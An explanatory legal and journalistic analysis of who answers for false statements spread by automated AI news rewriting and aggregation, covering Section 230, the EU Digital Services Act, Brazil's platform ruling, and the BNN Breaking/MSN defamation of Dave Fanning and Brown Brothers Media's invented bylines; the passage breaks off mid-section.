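# Accountability Gaps in the Automated Republication of Machine-Generated Content

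## How automated republication works and who can be held responsible

Automated republication is the copying of news and other text from one website to another by software, with little or no human review. Portals and search engines have carried other publishers' headlines for decades. With language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a site can now also paraphrase someone else's article and publish the result as its own (AI rewriting), and a search engine can write an answer from the pages it finds instead of listing them. A news item may pass through half a dozen companies and reach a reader without any of their employees having read it.

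An accountability gap exists when a false or harmful statement reaches readers and nobody can in practice make those who created, altered or spread it correct it or pay for the damage. This can happen even when the law is clear about which company is responsible, because that company may have no address, no assets or no real name.

### The steps of the pipeline

The republication pipeline is the chain of automated steps that copies, rewrites, publishes, ranks and summarises content. In an invented example, a court reporter at a city newspaper writes, "A broadcaster is on trial," without naming the defendant because the judge has forbidden the press to do so. The page is accurate and carries the reporter's byline, the date, the name of the court and an address for complaints.

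A scraper, software that copies text or images from other websites, collects the story within minutes. It keeps the headline and body but drops the byline, links and address for complaints. Nothing false has appeared yet, but the copy lacks the details a reader would need to check the story or ask for a correction.

The scraper passes the newspaper's story to a language model with an instruction to rewrite it. The model returns "A well-known radio presenter has appeared in court," although the story contained neither "well-known" nor "radio". Both additions are plausible, and both narrow the field of people a reader might suspect. Rewriting also removes the simplest evidence of copying, a matching string of words. Clumsy copies are easier to catch than a competent paraphrase with a new picture. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* describes Worldtimetodays.com,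 whose version of another site's article about Star Wars fans referred to "war of stars fans". The artwork on a second article there still had the watermark of Heavy.com, the site the article came from.

Building this part of the pipeline takes little money or skill. In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for a news site that ran on ChatGPT, and the site published 53 articles in one day. They were short, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, accurate. But if most of a site's articles are accurate, nothing prompts the operator (the person or company that runs the site and decides what it publishes) to check the rest.

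The site's software now fills in a page template, which requires a photograph. It searches an image library for "radio presenter" and the name of the city, and takes the top result, which shows a man who has hosted a morning programme there for years and has no connection with the trial. Because his photograph appears beside text about the defendant, the page presents him as the defendant, an accusation that no person wrote.

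The template also supplies an author. Edikan Umoh's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network in November 2026, describes the news site Futurism's investigation of Brown Brothers Media, a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications. The company ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with fabricated credentials. When Futurism asked for comment, it deleted dozens of profiles and articles and admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It then kept publishing AI-generated stories, some under an "editorial team" byline. If the author is invented, a letter from the presenter in the example reaches nobody.

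The page earns money through programmatic advertising, in which software buys and places advertisements, often without the advertiser knowing which site they will appear on. When a reader opens the page, an advertising exchange sends out a bid request, which offers the empty space to software that buys on behalf of brands. According to PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover*, researchers at the fraud-detection company HUMAN Security observed 240 million bid requests in seven days from the domains of one operation that used AI-generated content. Because a bid request is not a sale, this number indicates the scale of the traffic but is a poor measure of income. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that 141 well-known brands ran advertisements on such sites over two months.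 Operators also earn money from backlinks, which are links that raise another site's search rankings, as the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach explained to Waugh (2025) in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*.

Most readers arrive through an aggregator, a portal, app or feed that shows items from many publishers, usually chosen by software. PYMNTS contrasts search, where a person types a query, scans the results and chooses what to click, with feeds such as Google Discover, which show whatever their software predicts will interest the user. People who never asked about the trial therefore see the presenter's face above a headline about a court. Those who do not open the page see only the headline, a picture and the name of an unfamiliar site.

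Then somebody types the presenter's name into an answer engine (a search engine or chatbot that writes its own answers from other people's pages). The software retrieves the rewritten article and a biography of the presenter, and writes a single sentence saying that the host of the morning programme is on trial. It has merged two people, and neither page contains that sentence. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a real case of mistaken identity, in which a Google AI summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender.

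Measuring how often answer engines draw on machine-written pages is hard because it depends on detection software. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the citations in generative search engines, used the detector Pangram and excluded pages rated only "Possibly AI". The pages identified as AI-generated came from 1,754 domains, 66.2% of which supplied just one such page. The top 25 domains accounted for 2.9% of the total. If the detector is roughly right, a search company that blocked the top domains would leave nearly all of this material in place.

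An answer engine usually links to its sources, so a reader could trace a claim back, but *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that people click on external links less often when an AI summary appears in the results. Other scrapers collect the merged sentence, other models rewrite it, and their pages become material for the next answer. After a few rounds, the claim that the presenter is on trial appears on a dozen sites, and the repetition looks like confirmation. If the city newspaper later updates or removes its story, no step in the pipeline passes the change on.

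### Publishers, distributors and the republication rule

Schneier and Sanders start from an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company transmits whatever its customers say and is not liable for it, while a newspaper decides which words and quotations to print and is liable if they are defamatory. A publisher is responsible for a statement as its own, even without prior notice.

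Under the common law republication rule, whoever repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it. A newspaper cannot avoid liability by writing "according to another newspaper". There are exceptions, including one for fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, which protects the reporter in the example. The rewriting site probably could not rely on it, since its page is not accurate. In principle, the site's operator is the easiest defendant in the chain, though the presenter would have difficulty finding it. The operator published a false accusation, and blaming the software is unlikely to help. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest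 of its website.

Distributors, such as bookshops and newsstands, fall between carriers and publishers. Under the common law, they are liable for a libel only if they knew or had reason to know of it. Notice-based liability applies much the same idea to online services, which become responsible only when they learn of unlawful content, typically from a complaint, and fail to act. The European Union built its rules on that model, while the United States gave online services more protection.

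### Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act

Under subsection (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, courts may not treat the provider or user of an interactive computer service, in effect any online service, as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information offered online. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, among other exceptions.

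Immunity under Section 230 depends on who provided the information, and the phrase "in part" in the statute means that one sentence can have several providers. The rewriting site's operator used a model to write the text and software to pick the photograph, so it is at least partly responsible for developing the page and should not be immune. The feed has a much stronger claim to immunity because the headline and picture came from somebody else. It remains immune even after the presenter complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that telling a service about a defamatory post does not remove its immunity, and other American courts have largely followed.

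The answer engine is the difficult case. A defender of the company can point to subsection (f)(4), under which the services that Section 230 protects include providers of software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A summary is a digest, so Congress seems to have had such tools in mind. Critics can reply that this definition determines who may claim the protection, but not whether a given sentence is the company's own information or someone else's. Schneier and Sanders think the answer is fairly plain, because Google's summaries rewrite other people's words, while a traditional search engine points to them.

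Where the error arose probably matters more than either argument allows. If the answer engine repeats a false sentence from a page it retrieved, its owner can reasonably argue that another party provided the information. If the sentence became false only when the software combined two pages, nobody else provided it. The presenter's case is the second kind, but proving that may require a record of which pages the software retrieved, which the company holds.

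The statute's wording has not changed, and PolicyRisk's *Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material* (2026), a copy updated in September 2026, still describes the same protection. But the statute may be becoming less useful for ending lawsuits early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *Section 230*, their running coverage of the law on the site Techdirt, object that its real benefit was to end weak cases as early as possible. A company with only a defence may have to pay for more of a lawsuit before it wins, which gives some leverage to a claimant like the presenter and just as much to one with a bad case.

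### The Digital Services Act's three exemptions

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts three kinds of activity from liability. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the act as in force. The table is based on Articles 4 to 6 in the text published by the Council of the European Union.

| Exemption | What the company does | Conditions | Example in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
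| Mere conduit (Article 4) | Transmits a user's information through a network, or provides access to the network | Does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information | A reader's internet provider |
| Caching (Article 5) | Keeps a temporary automatic copy, only to make delivery to other users faster or safer | Does not change the information; follows the rules on access, updating and usage data; removes the copy promptly on learning that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered removal | A content delivery network, which holds copies of pages close to readers |
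| Hosting (Article 6) | Stores information at a user's request | Does not know of the illegal content and, for damages claims, is not aware of facts that make it apparent; or acts promptly after finding out | The firm that rents server space to the rewriting site |

These rules only determine when an intermediary is exempt from liability. Whether anyone is liable depends on other EU law or on national law, such as a member state's defamation law. The exemptions cover information provided by a user of the service, so a site that publishes its own rewritten articles is not exempt for them.

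The caching rule shows how a better pipeline could keep copies tied to their sources. To qualify for the exemption, a company must leave the text unchanged and delete its copy promptly once it knows the original has been removed. AI rewriting breaks this link because it changes the text and leaves no recognised source whose removal would trigger deletion.

The presenter's best route under the DSA is a notice to the firm that hosts the site. Under Article 16, the notice should give the exact web address and explain why the content is illegal. It counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent provider could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Because the judge has forbidden anyone to name the defendant, no public document shows that the presenter is not the defendant. A host might remove the page anyway, but it could also argue that the illegality was not apparent.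 Even a successful notice covers only the specific item it identifies. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor, so the host does not have to search for rewritten copies elsewhere.

Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, is the decisive passage for feeds and answer engines. Under it, a provider loses the exemptions if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, and it never has them for information it supplies itself. Under recital 22, indexing content or recommending it based on users' profiles does not by itself amount to specific knowledge. A feed that only ranks the false page therefore has a good chance of keeping the hosting exemption, if its service counts as hosting. An answer engine that composes a new sentence is closer to supplying the information itself, and in June 2026 a German court held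 Google liable for the content of its AI summaries.

### Presumed fault for paid and artificial reach

Brazil has tried a different approach, which considers how the content spread. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, a platform was liable for users' content only if it disobeyed a specific court order. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court (STF) held by eight votes to three that this rule was partly unconstitutional because it gave fundamental rights and democracy too little protection. STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025) describes the two disputes before the court. One concerned a fake Facebook profile created in a person's name and used to insult others, and the other concerned a group that users of the social network Orkut had set up to mock a teacher.

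For most unlawful content, a platform is now liable if it receives a notice and fails to remove the material. A claimant does not need a notice for paid advertisements and boosted posts, or for artificial distribution. In 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) wrote of a "presumption of responsibility" in these two situations, and described artificial distribution as the use of networks of chatbots or robots. On 17 June 2026 it revised both phrases. The text in TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a bulletin from a federal appeals court, refers to a rebuttable presumption of fault and to artificial mechanisms for the inorganic spread of unlawful content. A platform avoids liability if it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to make the content unavailable. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* explains that the STF wanted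 to avoid suggesting that automation is unlawful in itself.

A presumption is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the company that sold the promotion or kept the logs, but it helps the presenter less than it seems to. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's map of intermediary liability law, confirms that defamation is one of the exceptions in which the old rule survives. Under that rule, without a court order, the platform may remove the material but does not owe damages for leaving it up. The revised ruling does not specify which rule prevails when somebody pays to promote a defamatory page.

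One provision addresses republication directly. Once a court has found a statement offensive, every social network must remove posts with identical content after a simple notice, without a new ruling. This would work well against verbatim copies, but rewritten copies are deliberately not identical, so a platform could plausibly insist on a new court order for each one.

### Routes outside defamation law

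The rewriting site accepts the terms of its hosting firm, its advertising exchange and any portal that carries it, and the model's supplier also has terms. An operator that breaches these terms can lose its account or its income much faster than it would through a lawsuit. But the presenter is not a party to any of these contracts, so he can ask a company to enforce its terms and usually cannot compel it to.

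Article 14 of the DSA gives a platform's own rules some legal weight by requiring intermediaries to publish their restrictions on content and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately. Platforms can penalise violations by demoting an item, cutting off its advertising income, removing it or closing the account. Hosting providers must normally give the affected user a statement of reasons, except when the material is deceptive high-volume commercial content. That description fits many AI content farms, which are sites that publish large amounts of undisclosed machine-written text made to look like ordinary journalism.

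Unlike defamation law, data protection law lets the presenter demand a correction or erasure without first proving damage to his reputation. A page that shows his face and connects him to a trial contains personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles him to make this demand of whoever controls the data. The DSA does not affect that regulation. Exemptions for journalism complicate the claim, though a site with no journalists would have a weak case for invoking them.

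Consumer law protects the reader more than the person written about. A business that invents its authors may be misleading its customers, and a consumer authority can act even when no victim sues. Under the DSA, an online marketplace loses the hosting exemption for consumer claims if its presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself supplied the information, even if someone else did. No equivalent rule covers news feeds, where a reader can just as easily mistake the portal for the source.

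### Five questions for any case

Because each of these rules applies to a different act, it helps to ask the same five questions about every false statement that passes through the pipeline.

- **Who made the statement?** In the example the court reporter wrote something true. The rewriting model added two words, the site's software added the wrong face, and the answer engine produced the sentence that accuses the presenter by name.
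- **Who spread it?** The feed brought it to people who had not searched for it, and later scrapers multiplied it.
- **Who earned from it?** The site's operator and the advertising exchange did, and so, less directly, did the companies that run the feed and the answer engine.
- **Who could have checked it?** The operator could have by looking at one photograph. The companies behind the feed and the answer engine handle far too many pages to read each one, but they could have tested whether any source actually named the defendant before attaching a name to the charge.
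- **Who answered for it?** An answer means a correction, a removal, a payment or a sanction that somebody actually imposed. The presenter might persuade a hosting firm to take down one page, while the copies stay online and nobody pays him anything.

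## BNN Breaking and MSN: a rewriting site and the portal that carried it

BNN Breaking was a news website that the Indian-American advertising entrepreneur Gurbaksh Chahal launched in 2022 and ran from Hong Kong. MSN is Microsoft's news portal, which consists largely of other publishers' articles and opens by default in the company's Edge browser. In October 2023 both sites showed a photograph of the Irish radio presenter Dave Fanning above a report of a child abuse trial that had nothing to do with him. His position resembled that of the invented presenter in the previous section, but he identified the companies involved and sued them.

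### The wrong broadcaster

A broadcaster in Ireland was on trial on charges of sexual misconduct, and a court order barred the press from naming the defendant. According to The New York Times' *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* (2024), BNN used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's report and published the result because the trial was trending.

BNN's version appeared on 11 October 2023 under the headline "Prominent Irish Broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster where Fanning works, reported that the article described the defendant's identity as "withheld due to legal restrictions" and the charge as sexual activity with a child under 12. Fanning's photograph was at the top, so readers could take him to be the defendant.

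MSN republished the article the same day. For several hours it appeared on the default homepage for Edge users in Ireland. Both sites removed it the next day, but by then many people had contacted Fanning about it. The trial later ended in acquittal on all charges.

Nobody has published a record of how the photograph got there. The New York Times presumed that the software had paired the text with a generic picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster". Fanning's barrister told the High Court that his side believed a news-collecting program had malfunctioned. (A subheading in the Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case* wrongly attributed this belief to the court.) But if the software's task was to find a picture matching a vague description, it worked as designed, and it could do the same with any story whose subject the press cannot name.

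### How BNN produced its articles

BNN employed dozens of journalists for around $1,000 a month. Most were freelancers with limited experience, based in countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Nigeria. Former employees told The New York Times that they thought they had joined a legitimate news operation. They could occasionally report their own stories, but their main job was to upload other outlets' articles to a generative AI tool, which paraphrased them for BNN to publish. Chahal claimed to have created the tool, called ePiphany, but his staff assumed he had licensed another company's software.

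At first, employees had to "validate" each paraphrase by checking it for errors, and stories that nobody had checked carried the byline "BNN Newsroom" or "BNN Reporter". Then output rose to hundreds and sometimes thousands of stories a day. If fifty people had to check 2,000 stories in an eight-hour shift, each would have had about twelve minutes per story, with no time for other work. Chahal told Hemin Bakir, a journalist in Iraq who worked for BNN for almost a year, to concentrate on stories with many readers, such as those that MSN republished. But a story gains many readers only after publication, so the Fanning article met this criterion only after it had begun to cause damage.

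The generic bylines showed insiders which stories nobody had read. Chahal removed that signal by insisting on real names, and the tool began to assign employees' names to stories at random. Kasturi Chakraborty, the journalist in India whose name appeared on the Fanning article, said the software had generated it and picked her byline. When staff asked for the generic byline back, Chahal replied on WhatsApp, "When I do this, I won't have a need for any of you." Bakir told him the practice put journalists' integrity and careers at risk, and Chahal fired him.

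BNN sometimes altered articles after complaints without telling readers. When a lawyer complained that a story had invented quotations from him, BNN removed him from the story and changed its date to one before the publication of the opinion column he believed was its source. Later readers would have seen no sign of the error, and the new date would have falsely suggested that BNN's story came first.

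### How MSN chose its stories

O'Sullivan and Gordon's *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news*, published by CNN in late 2023, reported that MSN employed more than 800 editors in 2018. Microsoft began to replace them in 2020. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly replacing dozens of journalists with AI on MSN* described the loss of roughly 50 contractors who chose stories, wrote headlines and selected pictures, and further cuts reached senior editorial staff. Microsoft told CNN that it began moving in 2020 to a "personalized feed", which an algorithm tailors to readers' interests.

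Under the new system, Microsoft licenses a publisher's articles and shares the advertising revenue with it, and software decides which articles to show to which readers. How the software assesses a publisher's reliability is not public, and The Decoder's *Microsoft says it wants to use AI responsibly* says it is unclear how either articles or publishers are selected. Microsoft later told The New York Times that it combined automated systems with human review, but it had refused to tell CNN how many human editors remained. After admitting a publisher, people may well have made no further decisions about most of its stories.

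The software made an early mistake in 2020, when it confused two members of the pop group Little Mix, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly laying off more people from MSN in favor of AI*. In August 2023 MSN featured a false story that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence for the victims of the Maui wildfire. In September it carried an obituary of the basketball player Brandon Hunter under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". A program that swaps words for synonyms had replaced "dead" in the original headline. Scientific American counted dozens of similar articles on MSN within a week, including one in which a footballer "was affected by an harm for a interval".

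In the same month as the Fanning story, BNN also falsely reported that Dean Preston, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had resigned from office. Preston had only left Twitter, after an exchange with Elon Musk. MSN republished the story. BNN took more than 18 hours to correct the main claim, kept several invented quotations, and did not acknowledge the change.

Former MSN editors told CNN that stories from such low-quality sites would not have been prominent without the automation. They had an obvious interest in saying so, since some of them had lost their jobs to it, but the Hunter headline supports their claim because any editor would have rejected it at a glance. An editor might have missed the Fanning article, because its prose was presumably readable and someone in Seattle might not have recognised Fanning's face, though an editor in Dublin probably would have.

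Commenting publicly on these errors, a Microsoft spokesperson referred to "low quality articles contributed to the feed" and promised to work with partners so that they met Microsoft's standards. The quoted phrase puts the fault with the publishers, but the promise implies that Microsoft sets standards for them and can enforce those standards. No partner agreement seems to be public, so it is not known whether BNN had promised Microsoft accurate articles or agreed to cover Microsoft's legal costs.

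A dispute with *The Guardian* shows the limits of partners' control over how MSN presented their articles. In late October 2023 MSN republished the newspaper's report on Lilie James, a young woman found dead at a Sydney school, and its software added a poll inviting readers to guess whether her death was murder, accident or suicide. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president that the newspaper had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental generative AI to its journalism. She demanded that Microsoft take full responsibility. Microsoft disabled all polls on news articles. No partner had contributed anything false, and the offensive text came from the portal's own software.

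### Fanning's claim in the Irish High Court

Fanning sued BNN, Microsoft Operations Ireland Ltd and its American parent, Microsoft Corporation, for defamation and is seeking damages. He claims the article wrongly presented him as a criminal, a person of low moral standing and a danger to minors. The Journal's *Dave Fanning files defamation case over publication of news story* reports that, according to his side, the article also suggested he was a paedophile.

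The article never named him, so his case depends on the photograph. English courts have made such claims difficult. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the House of Lords held that a libel court must assume the ordinary reader has read the whole article, so accurate text can cancel out a misleading headline and picture. That decision does not bind Irish courts, and BNN's text could not have corrected the impression anyway, because it named nobody. Data protection law offers another route. The British businessman Dale Vince won damages under it after the Daily Mail pictured him beside a headline about another man (Tobitt, 2026, *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition*).

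BNN cannot easily escape liability by blaming its software, because defamation requires neither intention nor negligence, according to legalguide.ie, an Irish legal reference site. BNN's location made it a difficult defendant. Fanning needed the High Court's permission to serve papers on companies outside the European Union, and only after an extensive search did his solicitor establish that BNN had registered as a non-governmental organisation with an address in a Hong Kong office tower. On 15 January 2024 Mr Justice Cian Ferriter, having heard only Fanning's side, as is normal at that stage, gave permission to serve BNN. He wanted more information before allowing service on Microsoft Corporation, including whether there was evidence that MSN had shown the article outside Ireland or in places under the American parent's control, and he adjourned that point for a week.

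The press has reported no step in the case after that hearing. As of December 2026, there is no reported judgment or settlement. The parties may have settled privately, or the claim may still be waiting for trial.

Irish defamation law has changed in the meantime. Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O’Callaghan signs Defamation (Amendment) Act (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) lists the reforms in force from 1 March 2026, including a smaller role for juries in the High Court and a power for the Circuit Court to order the identification of anonymous posters. Mondaq's *New defamation regime set to come into operation* describes trial by judge alone as the rule for "future" proceedings, which suggests that Fanning's could still go before a jury. The identification power would have done little for him, because he knew who had founded BNN and still could not get an answer.

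### What became of BNN

Fanning's solicitors wrote to BNN and received no reply, but the article disappeared. BNN responded to the lawsuit with a new article accusing Fanning of "desperate tactics in money hustling lawsuit". According to former employees, Chahal often used the site this way against people who had crossed him.

Google hurt BNN more than any claimant did. The South African news agency GroundUp had found that BNN's rewrite of a GroundUp investigation into lottery corruption ranked far above the original in Google's results. GroundUp's *Google moves against notorious spam news website* reported in March 2024 that BNN had almost disappeared from those results after Google announced measures against unoriginal content. BNN stopped publishing in early April and deleted its articles.

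Within about a week, the same operation was running a new site, TrimFeed. Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham* quotes a pseudonymous researcher, Conspirador Norteño, who found many of the same bylines on both sites and suggested that the operation had moved to escape Google's penalty. TrimFeed closed in June 2024 after a reporter told Chahal that The New York Times was about to publish its investigation. Both addresses then led to BNNGPT, a chatbot. Chahal did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. He appears to have kept other businesses, including RedLotus, a Hong Kong company that sells AI-based targeted advertising.

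For Fanning, an Irish judgment against BNN might therefore be worth very little. He would have to ask a Hong Kong court to enforce it, and BNN, having taken no part in the Irish case, could object that the Irish court had no authority over it. Even if he won there, BNN might have no website and no income. Microsoft is a far more useful defendant because it has an Irish subsidiary and plenty of money. Irish law generally makes each of several wrongdoers liable for all the damage they caused together, so if Microsoft is liable at all, it may have to pay BNN's share as well.

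### Defences open to Microsoft

Irish law protects distributors through the defence of innocent publication, which Revised Acts' *Defamation Act 2009* (2009) sets out in section 27. A defendant has to prove three things:

- it was not the author, editor or publisher of the statement;
- it took reasonable care in relation to the publication;
- it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that its actions contributed to the publication of a defamatory statement.

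The section then lists people who do not count as authors, editors or publishers, beginning with those responsible for printing (Irish Statute Book, *Innocent publication*). A printer reproduces words that others have chosen. Microsoft would argue that MSN's software does much the same, because nobody at the company wrote the article or selected the photograph. Fanning would answer that choosing stories for a front page is what editors do. Until 2020 Microsoft paid people to do it on MSN, and they could not easily have claimed to be printers. It would be odd if the company could shed their legal responsibility by giving their work to a program.

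Even if Microsoft wins that point, it must still show reasonable care. Twitter suspended dozens of BNN accounts for spam and platform manipulation in June 2022. In January 2023, nine months before the Fanning article, Conspirador Norteño published evidence that much of BNN's coverage was lightly reworded copying, along with a simple way to detect it by computer. Microsoft could reply that copying is a copyright problem, and that a plagiarised article is often accurate because the original was. That reply is fair on the third condition but weaker on the second, because a company that licenses a news service ought to notice that the service seems to do little reporting of its own.

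Microsoft could also claim the European Union's hosting exemption. The DSA's version did not apply generally until February 2024, so the nearly identical rule in the older E-Commerce Directive would govern an article from October 2023. Its claim would be stronger if it took the article down promptly after the first complaint than if it ignored complaints for hours. Reports of the case do not establish when anyone first alerted the company.

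A defendant in a defamation case can make an offer of amends, which consists of a correction, an apology and compensation. The Council of the Bar of Ireland describes the procedure as a way to settle the claim. The previous version, from 1961, was open only to those who had defamed someone innocently. Microsoft may have considered an offer under the current version, but it has not commented publicly on the case.

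### Whether MSN was more than a host

Microsoft agreed to take BNN's articles, as it did with those of Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*, and it split the advertising revenue with BNN. Its software then put this article on a homepage that many people in Ireland had never chosen. Microsoft was therefore more involved than a hosting company, which rents space to customers and usually has no opinion about what they put there. A newspaper that prints a false agency report is liable under the republication rule, and on this view a portal that licenses the same report and puts it on its front page should be liable too.

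One can reply that none of this gave Microsoft knowledge of the article. Hosts also earn money from their customers, and an automated recommendation system does not understand the items it recommends. As noted in the previous section, European law does not treat recommendation based on users' profiles as specific knowledge of illegal content. If licensing and ranking were enough to create publisher liability, portals might drop every outlet that could not promise to pay the portals' legal costs. The big newspapers would easily survive this, but the *Limpopo Mirror*, a small South African paper whose stories BNN had apparently rewritten, might not.

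The reply is a strong objection to a duty to read every article, but a much weaker one to a duty to examine each partner. Microsoft had to deal with BNN once to license it, and an hour's research then would have turned up the suspended accounts and the evidence of copying. Small, honest publishers would have little to fear from such a check.

The hosting exemption also fits licensed content badly, because MSN obtained BNN's articles to fill its own pages. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it helps to optimise or promote its sellers' offers in a way that gives it knowledge of them or control over them. Placement on a default homepage is a form of promotion, but a court would have to decide whether software alone can give a company that knowledge or control. MSN was probably more than a host, and its liability should probably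 depend on whether it took reasonable care in choosing and keeping BNN as a partner. No Irish court has yet decided this.

### Five answers for the Fanning story

No person seems to have written the accusation. The original report was apparently accurate, the chatbot paraphrased it, and BNN's software added the photograph. The statement is still legally BNN's because BNN published it as its own article. MSN then spread it to people who would never have visited BNN, although Microsoft has not released a figure for how many people saw it.

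BNN and Microsoft both stood to earn from the page because they shared its advertising revenue. One article probably brought in very little in a day, so neither company had much reason to spend money checking it, and the mistake harmed someone else.

BNN could have prevented the error most easily. Its staff could have held back any story about an unnamed defendant that came with a photograph of a recognisable person, and software could have enforced that rule without interpreting the story. Microsoft could have applied the same rule to its feed or refused to license BNN.

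Both sites removed the article, and Microsoft had ended its agreement with BNN by June 2024. The company gave no reason that mentioned Fanning. No public record shows that anyone apologised to him or paid him. One reader sent an email beginning "You should be utterly ashamed of yourself" to Chakraborty, who was named as the article's author but had not written it.

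## AI content farms and the companies that rank and fund them

BNN Breaking started with no readers and gained them through MSN, while Brown Brothers Media bought websites that already had readers and a reputation. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded Brown Brothers Media in the early 2020s, and by 2025 it claimed more than 50 million page views a month. It stopped publishing in September 2026, within two weeks of an exposé by the news site Futurism.

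### Brown Brothers Media

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, traces the network back to a small group of sites, several of which the brothers had founded, including Justin's *Ideapod* and Lachlan's *Hack Spirit*. As the company automated its writing, it bought more sites, from established news outlets to hobby blogs. These included *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, a space news site more than thirty years old.

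According to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), the company bought publications that were each known for one kind of journalism, such as space travel, parenting or business news. It then filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month across the network, to reach as many readers as possible through Google and other platforms. Former insiders told the reporters that the company had dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024. A few months later, Justin Brown posted a video in which he said that writers should be "scared right now" about AI, but he did not mention the dismissals. Many of the company's writers had been gig workers in the Philippines and in Vietnam, where the brothers had settled, according to AV Club's *Read This*.

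The figure of 50 million page views comes from the company's press release about buying another site, *DMNews*, and outsiders cannot confirm it without internal data. If the figure is right, the network had more monthly page views than the American broadcaster NPR and nearly as many as *The Washington Post*.

*A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that *Space Daily*, which has an estimated ten million page views a month, ran articles by two authors who do not exist. The site described "Dr. Katherine Chen" as a former systems engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who had spent fifteen years designing autonomous systems for deep space missions, and "Dr. James Whitfield" as a researcher in aerospace medicine at the European Space Agency. The European agency had no record of Whitfield working there. NASA declined to comment, but its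 website does not mention a Katherine Chen.

BNN attached the names of real employees to articles they had not read, but those employees could at least complain. An invented engineer does a different kind of damage, because most people cannot judge a claim about spacecraft and so judge its author instead. Here the company had made up the author. Anyone who advertised on the site or ranked it could have discovered this by writing to the European Space Agency, as Futurism did.

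The company admitted that its bylines were invented and added, "That was wrong." It said that in May 2026 it had stopped using them and begun to correct or remove older articles. Its mass deletions during Futurism's investigation may have been part of that review or a reaction to the reporters. Either way, deleting the articles did not help people who had already read them. On 21 September, Tangermann still found nonsense on *Space Daily*. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company had halted publication by 30 September, at least temporarily.

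Most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google, where its sites often took the top places in the "For You" tab of Google News with very long, emotionally manipulative headlines and several slightly different versions of the same story. When the reporters approached Google, it gave a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. After they published, the sites disappeared from Google News. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek retelling that credits another outlet for its information, adds that a search for the exact name of one of the sites brought up only its social media accounts, mentions on other sites or unrelated organisations with the same name.

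The order of events suggests that the loss of Google's traffic stopped the company, though bad publicity alone may have been enough. The penalty was severe, and presumably buried whatever was left of three decades of human reporting on *Space Daily* along with the invented engineer's articles. Maggie Ortlieb, who ran *VegOut* for about ten years before selling it in the summer of 2025, said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website". A seller can ask for a contract that limits how the buyer uses the publication's name, but the owner of a struggling site can rarely insist on one.

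### News-USA Today and the invented staff of a real organisation

Journalists often quote staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. In the spring of 2026, a site called News-USA Today, which has no connection with the newspaper *USA Today*, quoted five EFF experts who do not exist: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. The quotes appeared over about two months, some of them in stories that had little to do with EFF's work. Morales, for example, appeared in a story about an Alabama family whose son had gone missing in Japan.

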